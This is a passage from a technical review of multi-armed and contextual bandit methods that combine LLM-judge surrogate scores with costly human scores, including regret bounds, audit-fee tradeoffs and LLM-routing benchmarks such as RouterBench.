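This guarantee requires a batch size of at least $8(\log T)^4$, which for 1,000 rounds means more than 18,000 customers in every batch. The theorem also assumes that the gaps are small compared with the noise in a batch average, since otherwise the first batch from each arm would be enough to identify the best one. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, that means gaps of roughly 0.003 or less. Few support teams would meet both conditions, so the case for using the method with ordinary scores rests mostly on experiments.

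### What the experiments found

The first simulation used a deliberately misleading judge, which gave the best of five arms an average surrogate reward of 0 and the others averages of 0.25 to 1. An algorithm that trusted the surrogate would have chosen a worse arm every time. Over 1,000 rounds and 100 repetitions, MLA-UCB had less regret than Cowan, Honda and Katehakis's ordinary algorithm for normal rewards with unknown variance. MLA-UCB's regret fell roughly linearly as the squared correlation rose. With a pool of at least 500 scores per arm, it did better than the ordinary algorithm whenever the squared correlation was above 0.1, and about 1,000 scores per arm gave nearly all of the benefit.

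In a second simulation, the rewards followed a wavy function of two customer features, and four kinds of prediction model supplied the surrogate rewards. Without noise, the squared correlation between surrogate and actual rewards averaged 0.85 for decision trees and 0.68 for neural networks. With the most noise, it fell to 0.16 for decision trees and 0.28 for neural networks. Better predictions generally led to less regret, even though neither the actual nor the surrogate rewards were normally distributed.

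Linear regression could not learn the wavy function, and its squared correlation was 0.002. With those predictions, MLA-UCB did about as well as the ordinary algorithm, despite its tighter multiplier. Most of MLA-UCB's advantage therefore seems to come from the surrogate rewards rather than the multiplier.

The batched version gave similar results with 100 customers per batch. It helped most when $m\Delta^2$ was about 1, which means a gap $\Delta$ of about 0.1 between the arms for a batch size $m$ of 100. A much larger gap is obvious after a batch or two, and if the gap is much smaller, even good estimates can't tell the arms apart in time.

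Ji and colleagues then tried two tasks with real data, repeating each 1,000 times. In the first, the algorithm chose between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. In each round, it sent a random batch of questions to one model, and its reward was the share answered correctly. The surrogate was the share of correct answers on the same questions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model the team could run itself.

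This surrogate is computed without the answers of the model under test and is identical for all three arms, so it contains no information about which arm is best. But it measures how hard the questions are, and the algorithm can use that to avoid underrating a model that was given a difficult batch. The average squared correlation was 0.146, and regret fell roughly in proportion, which would mean a reduction of about 15%.

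The second task used KuaiRec, a dataset from the video app Kuaishou with the reactions of 1,411 users to nearly all of 3,327 videos. Because the data are nearly complete, researchers can look up the reward for whichever video the algorithm picks. The algorithm chose among 20 videos, and the reward was the user's watch time divided by the video's length. A tree-based model, trained only on the other videos, predicted the reward from features of the user and the video. The squared correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards averaged 0.073, and regret again fell roughly in proportion.

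The savings of 15% and 7% are small, but the surrogates were weak. A judge that reads the actual reply should often do better. The judge in the worked example has a squared correlation of 0.53 even on configuration B.

### Treating old scores as rewards

Earlier methods use old data more directly, by averaging them with the new rewards. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) studies old rewards that come from a different distribution, such as past sales in another country. It proves that if there is no limit on how much the distributions differ, no algorithm can both beat ordinary UCB when the old data are accurate and match it when they are not.

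The proof also uses two worlds. Arm 1 is slightly better in the first and arm 2 is slightly better in the second, but the old data are the same in both and favour arm 1. An algorithm that reduces its regret in the first world by rarely trying arm 2 will also rarely try it in the second, so it won't correct its mistake there, even with unlimited old data.

Their own algorithm, MIN-UCB, therefore requires a number $V$ that is at least as large as the difference between an arm's old and new averages. It computes the ordinary upper bound from the $n$ new rewards, and a second bound from the new and old rewards together:

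$$\frac{n\bar Y + N\bar X}{n+N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2t/\delta_t)}{n+N}} + \frac{N}{n+N}\,V$$

where $\bar X$ is the average of the $N$ old rewards and $\delta_t$ is a small error probability. The algorithm uses whichever bound is lower. If $V$ is large, that will be the ordinary one, and the old data have no effect.

For an inferior arm with gap $\Delta$, let $\omega$ be $V$ plus the arm's old average minus its new one. Cheung and Lyu show that each old reward is worth $(1-\omega/\Delta)^2$ new ones if $\omega$ is smaller than $\Delta$, and nothing otherwise. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. With a gap of 0.2 and $V$ = 0.1, an old reward is worth a quarter of a new one if the old average is accurate, and nothing if the old average is 0.1 too high. If the old average is 0.1 too low, an old reward is worth as much as a new one, because underrating a bad arm helps the algorithm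 drop it.

If the old data were judge scores, configuration B's scores would be 0.096 too high, so $V$ would have to be at least 0.096 and $\omega$ at least 0.192. Because $\omega$ would far exceed the gap of 0.04, MIN-UCB would gain nothing from the judge, even though the same judge halves MLA-UCB's regret. MLA-UCB gets both scores for every live reply and can learn how they are related, while MIN-UCB gets no judge scores for live replies.

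Pooling can be better when $V$ is very small, because old rewards can then replace new ones almost entirely, whereas MLA-UCB must try each inferior arm a minimum number of times. In simulations with four arms, 10,000 rounds and 10,000 old rewards per arm, MIN-UCB clearly beat ordinary UCB when $V$ was small and matched it when $V$ was large. A version that always used the pooled bound did badly when $V$ was large. In practice, the greater danger is setting $V$ too small, since the pooled bound could then be below the best arm's true average and the algorithm might neglect that arm for most of the run.

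*Contextual* versions of this problem, in which the best arm varies from case to case, have the same difficulty. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) also assumes that the learner knows a limit on the bias. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) loosens the requirements on the old data by accounting for the direction of the bias. For best-arm identification, *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) tests an algorithm on misleading old data and on old data that exaggerate the best arm's lead.

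### Surrogates with a known average

MLA-UCB is closer to an older technique from computer simulation called control variates. A control variate is a quantity that has a known average and varies with the quantity of interest. Verma and Hanawal (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Control Variates*, brought the technique to bandits with an algorithm called UCB-CV. In one of their examples, a platform that assigns jobs to servers has to find the fastest server. The size of each job and the average size of all jobs are known, so the platform can correct a server's average time if that server happened to get large jobs.

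UCB-CV makes the same correction as MLA-UCB, but with the known average in place of the pool's. The variance falls by the same factor, $1-r^2$. However, UCB-CV uses a much more conservative multiplier, which weakens its regret bound. With a gap of 0.2, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the coefficient of $\log T$ in the bound is about 14, higher than the 10.2 an ordinary algorithm can achieve without a surrogate. The bound therefore does not show that the surrogate helps, although UCB-CV did beat several ordinary algorithms in simulations with ten arms.

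Nobody knows a judge's exact average score on future replies, and an error in the average used shifts the arm's estimate by the slope times that error. More live data cannot remove this shift. When Verma and Hanawal gave the algorithm slightly wrong averages, its regret rose, and with large errors it did worse than algorithms that ignored the surrogate. MLA-UCB avoids the problem by treating the pool's average as an estimate and including that estimate's uncertainty in the first part of the confidence bound.

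*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Control Variates* (Verma, Hanawal and Rajkumar, 2026) considers the reverse of optional auditing, where the algorithm always sees the true reward but sees the surrogate only in some rounds. The paper's method, UCB-LCV, estimates an arm's average reward separately from the rounds with and without the surrogate, then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. A reward with a surrogate is as informative as $1/(1-r^2)$ rewards without one, where $r$ is the correlation between the surrogate and the reward. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 rewards, half of them with a surrogate, are as informative as about 313 rewards without one.

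In simulations, UCB-LCV's regret fell steadily as the surrogate became available more often. The weights depend on the same random data as the estimates, which prevented a proof of a regret bound for a limited number of rounds. UCB-LCV still needs the surrogate's true average, and a large enough error in that average again made it worse than an ordinary bandit.

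## When is a human score worth buying during learning?

MLA-UCB gets the true reward on every pull. When that reward is an expert's grade, the team can save money by leaving some replies unread. In the setting of Krueger and colleagues, regret includes a fee $c$ for each reward the algorithm chooses to see:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t} + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the best arm's mean human score, $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the arm chosen in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the algorithm pays in that round and 0 if not. The fee must be in the same units as the reward, so if a perfect reply is worth $2 to the company, a $0.20 review costs 0.1.

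### When to stop paying

A human score is worth buying only if it might improve the choice of arm for enough later customers. Suppose a team has 10,000 customers, a fee of 0.1 per human score, and two configurations whose human scores each have a standard deviation of 0.4. To estimate a gap of $\Delta$ between their mean scores with a standard error of $\Delta/2$, the team needs about $2.56/\Delta^2$ human scores in total.

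| Gap | Human scores needed | Total fees | Loss if every customer gets the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 256 | 26 | 1,000 |
| 0.03 | 2,844 | 284 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 25,600 | 2,560 | 100 |

If the gap between the two configurations is 0.10, human scores are worth much more than they cost. At 0.01, the team would need more scores than it has customers, so it should pick either configuration without buying any. Buying scores breaks even at a gap of about 0.03. Since the team doesn't know the gap beforehand, it has to buy some scores to find out whether more are worth buying.

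Once an algorithm has good reason to stop buying human scores, it has no reason to resume later. Krueger and colleagues explain that a round without a purchase leaves the algorithm with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it. The next human score is therefore worth no more than the one it just skipped.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that an algorithm can buy all its scores first and then use a single arm for everyone else without increasing its expected regret. Their proof converts any algorithm that mixes paid and unpaid rounds into one of this form. The new algorithm simulates the original but runs all the paid rounds first, in their original order. This does not change what it learns, because the unpaid rounds reveal nothing. It then picks one of the unpaid rounds at random and uses that round's arm for all remaining customers. If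 the original algorithm gave configuration A to 6,000 customers in unpaid rounds and B to 3,000, the new one uses A for all 9,000 with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, so the expected regret is the same.

This argument holds only if the arms' reward distributions stay the same. If the company changes a configuration's underlying model, or a new kind of customer arrives, old scores become less reliable and buying new ones may be worthwhile again.

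The usual bandit rules can't determine when to stop buying human scores. Buying a score always lowers the current round's reward by $c$, so a rule that picks whatever looks best for this round never buys one. Calculating the value of one more score doesn't work well either. If A has succeeded on 40 of 50 scored replies and B on 35 of 50, one more success would raise B's average from 0.70 to only 0.706. No single score can change the choice, so the calculation values the next score at zero, although another hundred scores might well put B ahead.

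Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many scores it would take to change the algorithm's choice. Their formula gives 53 for this example, which would cost 5.3 in total. Under a normal approximation, committing to A now has an expected loss of about 0.0052 per customer, because B might be better. With 9,900 customers left, the expected loss totals 52, which exceeds the cost of the scores, so the algorithm keeps buying them. With 900 left, it totals only 4.7, so the algorithm commits to A. Krueger and colleagues also multiply the expected loss by an adjustable factor, which is 1 here. In their simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better across different fees.

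Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, use confidence intervals instead. Their algorithm takes the arm with the highest lower bound as a fallback. It stops paying once no other arm's upper bound exceeds the fallback's lower bound by more than

$$w = \left(\frac{8c\log(2KT/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $K$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ is the permitted error probability. For two arms, 10,000 customers, a fee of 0.1 and $\delta$ = 5%, $w$ is about 0.10. This is well above the break-even gap of 0.03 in the table, mainly because the intervals have to hold throughout the run. Without this stopping rule, a version of the algorithm that kept buying until one arm was clearly best did much worse when the gap was small.

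Tucker and colleagues also tested a rule that buys a score if it would lower a bound on future regret by more than the fee. The older rule, from Krueger and colleagues, stopped buying scores earlier and was much more likely to choose the wrong arm. The older rule worked well when the gaps between arms were small and the runs were short, but the newer rule was better for large gaps and long runs.

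### How fees change the growth of regret

The break-even calculation also explains how regret grows with the number of customers. If telling two arms apart takes $k/\Delta^2$ scores, the fees come to $ck/\Delta^2$, while ignoring the difference costs at most $T\Delta$. The two are equal when

$$\Delta = \left(\frac{ck}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

and each is then $(ck)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. In the table's example, $k$ is 2.56 and each comes to about 295. With eight times as many customers, this figure would be four times as large. In an ordinary bandit, where worst-case regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, it would be 2.8 times as large.

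Tucker and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. In their proof, each arm is a coin, and one coin's probability of heads is higher than the others' by a small amount $\varepsilon$. After $n$ observed flips, this difference can change the probability of any decision by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon^2$ flips, the algorithm's choices barely depend on which coin is best. When $\varepsilon$ is $(c/T)^{1/3}$, the price of enough flips and the reward lost without them are both of order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

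Regret grows more slowly when the gaps stay fixed as the number of customers increases. For independent arms with normally distributed rewards of variance $\sigma^2$, Schur and colleagues prove that the sum of regret and fees must eventually be at least

$$2\sigma^2\left(\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\Delta_a + c_a}{\Delta_a^2} + \frac{c_{a^*}}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\right)\log T$$

where $c_a$ is the fee for arm $a$, $a^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. The last term covers scores for the best arm, which cost money even though choosing that arm causes no regret. With two arms and equal fees, the bound is $1 + 2c/\Delta$ times what it would be if scores were free. A fee of 0.1 therefore doubles it at a gap of 0.20 and makes it six times as large at a gap of 0.04.

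They also allow fees to differ, because an expert can check a short factual answer much faster than a legal argument. If similar configurations have similar quality, their algorithm can learn about an expensive arm from similar, cheaper ones. In a simulation where one arm became increasingly expensive to score, this algorithm's regret hardly changed, but regret rose for methods that ignored the differences in fees.

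Fees also raise regret to order $T^{2/3}$ when the rewards are adversarial, meaning that they can follow any pattern over time. Regret then compares the algorithm with the single arm that would have done best over the whole run. The algorithm can't safely stop paying, because the arm that has done best so far might do badly from then on. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, give an algorithm with regret, including fees, of order

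$$(cK\log K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T\log K}$$

and prove that this is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm can pay to see the reward of any arm in each round, including arms it did not choose. For the support team, that would mean having other configurations answer the same request and asking the expert to grade those replies too.

The $T^{2/3}$ comes from balancing fees against regret. Suppose the algorithm buys $m$ scores spread randomly over the run. The fees are $cm$, and the limited feedback leaves a regret of about $T/\sqrt{m}$, ignoring a factor for the number of arms. The sum is smallest at $m = (T/2c)^{2/3}$. With 10,000 customers and a fee of 0.1, the algorithm buys about 1,360 scores for 136 and loses another 271 through poorly informed choices. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* uses this balance in an algorithm that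 keeps the $T^{2/3}$ guarantee for adversarial rewards. If the rewards come from fixed distributions, its regret grows only with $\log T$.

In *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) extend this work to cases where the best arm depends on the request. They describe each request with $d$ numerical features and assume that each arm's expected loss is a linear function of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, the adversarial bound becomes $(cKd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so it is twice as large with eight features as with one. One of their two algorithms achieves $\log T$ growth when the linear functions stay fixed over time, but its guarantee can be very weak if some kinds of request are rare. The other avoids this problem, but its bound has extra logarithmic factors. Both need to know exactly how often each kind of request occurs, which a support team could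 only estimate.

### Choosing between a judge score and a human score

Multi-fidelity methods can drop weak arms without human scores because they assume a known limit $\zeta$ on the judge's average error for any arm.

Suppose $\zeta$ is 0.05 and the judge scores 2,000 replies from each of five configurations, for $100 in total. With 95% confidence, all five judge averages are within about 0.036 of their long-run values, so each human average is within 0.036 + 0.05 = 0.086 of the observed judge average.

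| Configuration | Judge average | Possible human average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.91 | Keep |
| B | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.88 | Keep |
| C | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.83 | Keep |
| D | 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.71 | Drop |
| E | 0.55 | 0.46 to 0.64 | Drop |

The worst end of A's interval is still better than the best end of D's or E's, so the team can drop both without asking a human. If each remaining configuration needs 1,000 human scores, the total is $100 + $600 = $700, compared with $1,000 for scoring all five without a judge. More judge scores would narrow the intervals, but never to less than 0.05 on either side. C is 0.08 behind A, which is less than $2\zeta$, so no number of judge scores could rule it out.

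Poiani and colleagues prove a tight lower bound on the total cost of finding the best arm in this way. Their analysis suggests each arm has its own best level of accuracy. In this example, judge scores are enough for D and E, while the other three need human scores.

The method can fail badly if the assumed limit is too low. Suppose D writes short, correct replies that the judge scores too low, and its true human average is 0.84 while A's is 0.80. The judge then underrates D by 0.22, when the assumed limit is 0.05. The algorithm drops D without any human scores, so it never gets evidence of the mistake. Over 10,000 customers, the total loss in human score is at least 400, and it grows with each new customer. Setting the limit too high does much less harm. With $\zeta$ at 0.20, the intervals would all overlap, and the team would have wasted $100 on judge scores.

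A team could protect itself by buying 50 human scores for each configuration, at $10 per configuration, before dropping any. D's human average would then be about 0.84, with a standard error of 0.06. That is far enough from the judge's 0.62 to show clearly that the assumed limit is wrong.

### Judges that improve with use

A fixed limit also makes no allowance for a judge that improves during the run. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge whose average error on an arm shrinks as the algorithm buys more judge scores for that arm. The algorithm must know a limit $B_a(n)$ on the error in the average of the first $n$ judge scores for arm $a$. For each arm, it computes one upper bound from the human scores and another from the judge scores, adding $B_a(n)$ to the second. It takes the smaller of the two bounds for each arm and samples the arm where that value is highest.

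Older rules buy judge scores for an arm until the statistical margin falls below a threshold $\gamma$, then switch to human scores. The new algorithm, TACC, may buy a few more judge scores before switching if they would lower $B_a(n)$ by at least a set amount. The extra scores can never cost more than one human score in total. These few cheap scores may rule out an arm that would otherwise need many expensive human scores.

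Lu and colleagues' bound weights the gap in each round by the price of the score. An inferior arm with gap $\Delta$ that judge scores cannot rule out may need a number of human scores proportional to $\log(T)/\Delta^2$, where $T$ is the largest number of scores the budget could buy. If a few extra judge scores do rule the arm out, their cost replaces that term in the bound. The improvement therefore depends on how many arms the older rule narrowly fails to eliminate.

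Lu and colleagues tested TACC on four prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The expensive score was whether the answer matched a reference label. The main experiment used a simulated weak judge, whose average score for an arm was the arm's true accuracy plus 0.05, plus an error that shrank according to a formula as the algorithm bought more judge scores. A judge score cost 1 unit and an expensive score cost 500, so the budget of 128,000 units could buy at most 256 expensive scores. The table shows average regret over 200 runs.

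| Method | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| TACC | 4,023 | 247 |
| Same bounds, without the extra judge scores | 5,201 | 290 |
| Older rule with a fixed threshold | 5,359 | 282 |
| Expensive scores only | 5,083 | 287 |

TACC's regret was about 21% lower than that of a method using only expensive scores. The other two methods that used the judge did no better than one that ignored it, so even a judge that improves can fail to help if the algorithm switches at the wrong time.

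This is weak evidence about real judges. The simulated judge's lasting bias was 0.05 for every arm, so it could not change their order. Every method that relied on a bias limit was also given a correct one, which a real team would have to obtain. A more basic problem is that the judge in the model improves simply by being used. In practice, a team would usually calibrate an LLM judge with human scores, whose cost would also have to be counted. Updating the judge would also change its scores for every arm at once, whereas in the model each arm's judge scores improve separately. Lu and colleagues list the assumption of a known bias limit and the separate improvement as limitations.

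### Putting a price on audits when the judge is always on

Optional auditing doesn't require the judge's bias to be bounded or the judge to improve, as long as the audit probabilities are correct. But when the judge scores every round, the learner gets information even in rounds where it doesn't buy a human score, which changes when buying one is worthwhile. Schur and colleagues' proof no longer applies, and buying all the human scores first can be a poor strategy.

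Lee and Kosorok give an example with two arms, in which the judge flags the same share $q$ of replies from each arm. Unflagged replies always get a human score of 0.5. Flagged replies get a 1 if they come from the better arm and a 0 if they come from the worse one. The flags alone can't identify the better arm, but they show which replies a human should score to find out.

Suppose 1% of replies have a flag, and the algorithm can buy 50 human scores for 10,000 customers. If it waits for the first flag before buying a score, it serves about 100 customers on average, half of them with the wrong arm. That one score identifies the better arm. Each wrong choice adds 0.01 to the regret, so the total is about 0.5. If the algorithm must decide whether to buy before seeing the flag, then by Lee and Kosorok's theorem its expected regret is at least 25 for at least one of the two possible best arms,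 because most of the scores it buys will be uninformative.

Their general algorithm chooses among $N$ candidate rules for assigning arms to requests. With $B$ human scores, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KT\log N}\left(1+\sqrt{T/B}\right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that the dependence on $\sqrt{T/B}$ is unavoidable in general. With 10,000 customers, buying 500 scores instead of all 10,000 makes the bound about 2.7 times as large. The bound has a fixed number of human scores and no fee. If a team adds a fee of $c$ per score and chooses $B$ to minimise the total, the result is again of order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

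This bound does not depend on the judge's accuracy, so it is the same for an excellent judge and a useless one. Wu's bound does depend on where human scores are informative, and it includes the regret from customers served while the algorithm waits for a reply worth auditing. But Wu's method also has a fixed cap on audits, and it needs a complete list of possible reward patterns that includes the true one. In Wu's simulations, errors in that list could remove or reverse the advantage of an adaptive method based on it.

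Ji and colleagues show how regret falls as the correlation between judge and human scores rises, but their algorithm receives a human score in every round. Ao and colleagues assign a cost to both judge scores and audits, but they aim to identify the best arm, not to limit regret. No theorem yet seems to combine an always-available judge of unknown bias, a fee for each audit, and regret that falls as the judge gets better. A matching lower bound and a proof of when such an algorithm should stop auditing also seem to be missing.

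A rough calculation suggests what such a theorem might show. If the team has plenty of judge-scored replies from every configuration, one audit is worth up to $1/(1-r^2)$ human scores without a judge, where $r$ is the correlation. At a gap of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.9, the 2,844 human scores in the first table would fall to about 540, and their fees from 284 to 54. Telling the two configurations apart would clearly be worthwhile. The worst-case total would be multiplied by $(1-r^2)^{1/3}$, a reduction of 43% at a correlation of 0.9 and 20% at 0.7. This calculation leaves out the cost of learning how the judge's scores relate to human ones, and it assumes that the judge-scored replies come from an archive or an offline test. If they come from live customers, half of those customers get the worse configuration while the team collects the replies.

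## What changes when the best arm depends on the request?

Using one configuration for every request can lower average quality a lot when different configurations suit different requests. Suppose half the requests are about refunds and half are about technical faults. Experts would give configuration A's replies an average score of 0.80 on refunds and 0.70 on faults, and configuration B's replies 0.70 on refunds and 0.80 on faults. Either configuration alone averages 0.75, while sending each request to the better one averages 0.80. Over 10,000 customers, that difference of 0.05 adds up to the total score of 500 perfect replies.

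A contextual bandit algorithm receives some information about each request, called the context, before it picks an arm. Its regret compares each choice with the best arm for that request, so always choosing A adds regret on every request about a technical fault.

LLM routing, where the context is a prompt and the arms are language models, is a natural use for such algorithms. *Nectar*, a public dataset, contains GPT-4's judgments of several models' answers to 183,000 prompts. For six of those models, *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* reports how often each gave the best answer. The most successful, a version of GPT-4, did so on only 31.9% of prompts.

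### A linear model for each arm

With two kinds of request, a team could run a separate bandit for each. Real prompts vary too much for that, so routers usually convert each prompt into a list of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, which places similar prompts close together. The simplest model assumes that arm $a$'s expected score on a request with embedding $x$ is $\theta_a^\top x$, a weighted sum of those numbers with weights $\theta_a$ that the algorithm has to learn. The contextual version of UCB then picks the arm with the largest

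$$\hat\theta_a^\top x + \beta\sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1} x}, \qquad V_a = \lambda I + \sum_{s} x_s x_s^\top$$

where $\hat\theta_a$ is the current estimate of the weights, the sum runs over the requests on which the algorithm has seen arm $a$'s score, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The square root is the uncertainty term, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts.

Suppose the embedding is $(1, 0)$ for a refund request and $(0, 1)$ for a fault. The uncertainty term then depends only on how many requests of that kind the arm has scores for. With $\lambda = 1$, an arm with 100 scored refunds and 4 scored faults has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.10, on the next refund and $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, on the next fault, so the algorithm is more likely to try the arm on a fault. With real embeddings, a score on one prompt also reduces the uncertainty on similar prompts,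 so the algorithm can learn about prompts it has never seen.

### Why an average correction is no longer enough

When one arm serves every request, only the judge's average error on each arm matters. Choosing an arm for each request requires a more accurate judge, because errors that cancel in the average can still put the arms in the wrong order on individual requests. Suppose the judge scores B correctly but scores A 0.12 too low on requests about refunds and 0.12 too high on requests about faults. If the two types are equally common, A's average score is correct, but the judge can still rank A and B wrongly on either type.

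| | Refunds | Technical faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, human score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A, judge score | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| B, human score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B, judge score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Both arms have an average residual of zero, so correcting each arm's average changes nothing. But a router that relies on the judge's scores sends refunds to B and faults to A, the wrong arm every time. Its replies average 0.70, so the team would have done better without routing.

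The weighted correction from earlier can fix this, because each reply's corrected score is right on average. Using these scores as the rewards in the linear model removes the judge's bias for refunds and faults separately.

This takes many more audits, however. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 for the human scores and 0.3 for the residuals. With 1,000 judged replies and 100 audits for each configuration on each kind of request, the corrected averages would put A ahead on refunds almost 99% of the time. The example needs 400 audits in total. Five configurations and twelve kinds of request would need 6,000, which would take the expert 120 working days. A linear model can reduce the number by sharing information between similar requests, but only if the scores follow a roughly linear pattern.

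### Pooling true and surrogate rewards

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* instead uses surrogate rewards to learn about the models that the router did not choose. The router always receives the true reward of the model it picks. A small neural network, trained beforehand on benchmark results, then predicts how much better or worse other models would have done on the same question. The network makes these predictions without the other models' answers, because those models were never run on the question.

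The first algorithm, CABS-C, pools both kinds of reward. Each round runs as follows.

1. The algorithm receives a question. A second predictor estimates how each model will perform on it, and the algorithm uses these estimates to link pairs of models at random, with a somewhat higher chance for pairs whose predicted performance differs.
2. It sets a probability for choosing each model, weighing the expected reward against how much it would learn about that model and the models linked to it.
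3. It draws a model, observes its true reward, and gets surrogate rewards for the linked models.
4. It subtracts its running estimate of each model's surrogate bias.
5. It divides each reward by the probability of observing it and uses true and surrogate rewards together to update one linear model per arm.

The bias estimate in step 4 is a weak point. It averages the difference between the surrogate and the algorithm's own prediction, and that prediction comes partly from earlier surrogates. It is also a single number per model, so it would be zero for configuration A in the table above.

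The regret bound shows what pooling could gain. With $K$ models and $m$ surrogate rewards per round, it is of order

$$\sqrt{d\,\frac{K}{m+1}\,T\log\frac{T}{d}} \;+\; \varepsilon K\sqrt{\frac{T}{m+1}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible noise in a surrogate after subtracting its constant bias. Four surrogates per round would reduce the first term by 55%, as if the router had a fifth as many models to explore. The second term is the price of the noise.

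According to the paper, the first term dominates if $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $\sqrt{d/K}$, which is about 3.4 in one benchmark, where $d$ is 128 and $K$ is 11. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so almost any surrogate would meet this condition. Pooling still did worse than ignoring the surrogates in several of the paper's experiments, which suggests that the constants the bound omits matter or that its assumptions fail.

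The most doubtful assumption is that the remaining noise averages zero on every question. The researchers checked whether a question's embedding could predict the surrogate's errors better than a constant for each model. Using the embedding reduced the mean squared error of that prediction by 5% to 13%, depending on the benchmark and how heavily they weighted cost. The surrogate's bias therefore varies by question, though these figures include only the variation that a linear rule can detect.

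They also point out that surrogates alone can't separate this kind of bias from real differences in quality. If a model's surrogate scores are high on coding questions, the model may be good at coding or the surrogate may overrate it there. As an extension, they suggest estimating the bias separately for each category, such as coding or mathematics.

### Keeping two learners

The second algorithm, CABS-D, combines two learners. One is CABS-C. The other, SquareCB in the theoretical analysis, uses only true rewards, not the surrogates, and chooses a model less often the further its predicted reward is below the highest predicted reward. For each question, both learners assign a probability to every model, and CABS-D samples a model from a weighted mixture of the two distributions. It then multiplies each learner's weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell}$, where $\hat\ell$ is the learner's estimated loss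 in that round and $\eta$ is a learning rate.

Suppose the surrogates are misleading and CABS-C's estimated losses add up to 20 more than SquareCB's. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, CABS-C's weight would be $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, times SquareCB's, and it would control about 12% of the choices. That share would shrink further if it kept doing worse. With pooling, the router has only one set of estimates, and every misleading surrogate has already changed it. The regret bound for CABS-D is the smaller of the two learners' bounds, plus an overhead for finding out which is better.

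CABS-D weakens this protection by estimating CABS-C's losses partly from surrogate rewards. A surrogate that overrates the models CABS-C prefers can therefore also make CABS-C look more successful than it is. A team adapting the method could score both learners on true rewards alone, although those estimates would be noisier.

### What the routing benchmarks found

The researchers tested both algorithms on three benchmarks by replaying stored answers. RouterBench has about 35,000 questions with answers from 11 models, which GPT-4 marked as right or wrong. SPROUT has about 44,000 questions, with scores from Llama 3.1 70B. Open LLM Leaderboard v2 checks 18 models' answers against a key. None of the rewards were human scores, and the first two benchmarks treated an LLM judge's verdict as the true reward, so the results can't show whether a router can overcome judge bias.

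The reward was accuracy minus $\rho$ times the cost in dollars. On RouterBench, a version of GPT-4 is right 78.1% of the time at about $0.0032 a question, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is right 61.9% of the time at $0.00024. With $\rho$ = 100, the average reward is 0.46 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-3.5, so the router should use GPT-4 only when it is much more likely than GPT-3.5 to be right. The table shows average rewards on RouterBench over ten runs, using linear models.

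| Method | Low cost weight | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB (contextual UCB, true rewards only) | 0.628 | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| Linear Thompson sampling (true rewards only) | 0.651 | 0.573 | 0.538 |
| CABS-C (pooled) | 0.635 | 0.531 | 0.496 |
| CABS-D (two learners) | 0.675 | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| LinUCB given every model's true reward | 0.684 | 0.602 | 0.566 |

CABS-D came fairly close to the performance of a router given every model's true reward. Pooling was worse than LinUCB in two of the three columns. CABS-D's average lead over the best competing online method was 2.3% on RouterBench, 0.8% on SPROUT and 7.0% on the Leaderboard. Some of the competing methods did worse than random choice on the Leaderboard, which makes the 7.0% lead less impressive. With a high cost weight, CABS-D scored 0.195 there and random choice scored 0.189.

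By default, CABS-D uses only the surrogates that predict an unusually large difference from the chosen model. Its average reward on RouterBench at the low cost weight fell from 0.675 to 0.643 when it used all of them, even though the bound improves with every extra surrogate.

In another test, the researchers lowered the surrogate rewards of the better half of the models, raised those of the worse half, and added noise. In the medium setting, LinUCB's average regret per question was 0.289. CABS-C's regret rose from 0.302 with the original surrogates to 0.325 with the most distorted ones, and CABS-D's rose from 0.251 to 0.266. CABS-D kept most of its lead over LinUCB even with the most distorted surrogates, so part of that lead may come from how it explores. Each model's distortion also had the same average on every question, which is the kind of bias step 4 is meant to remove. A harder test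 would use surrogates that overrate a model on some questions and underrate it on others.

### Choosing which past replies to score

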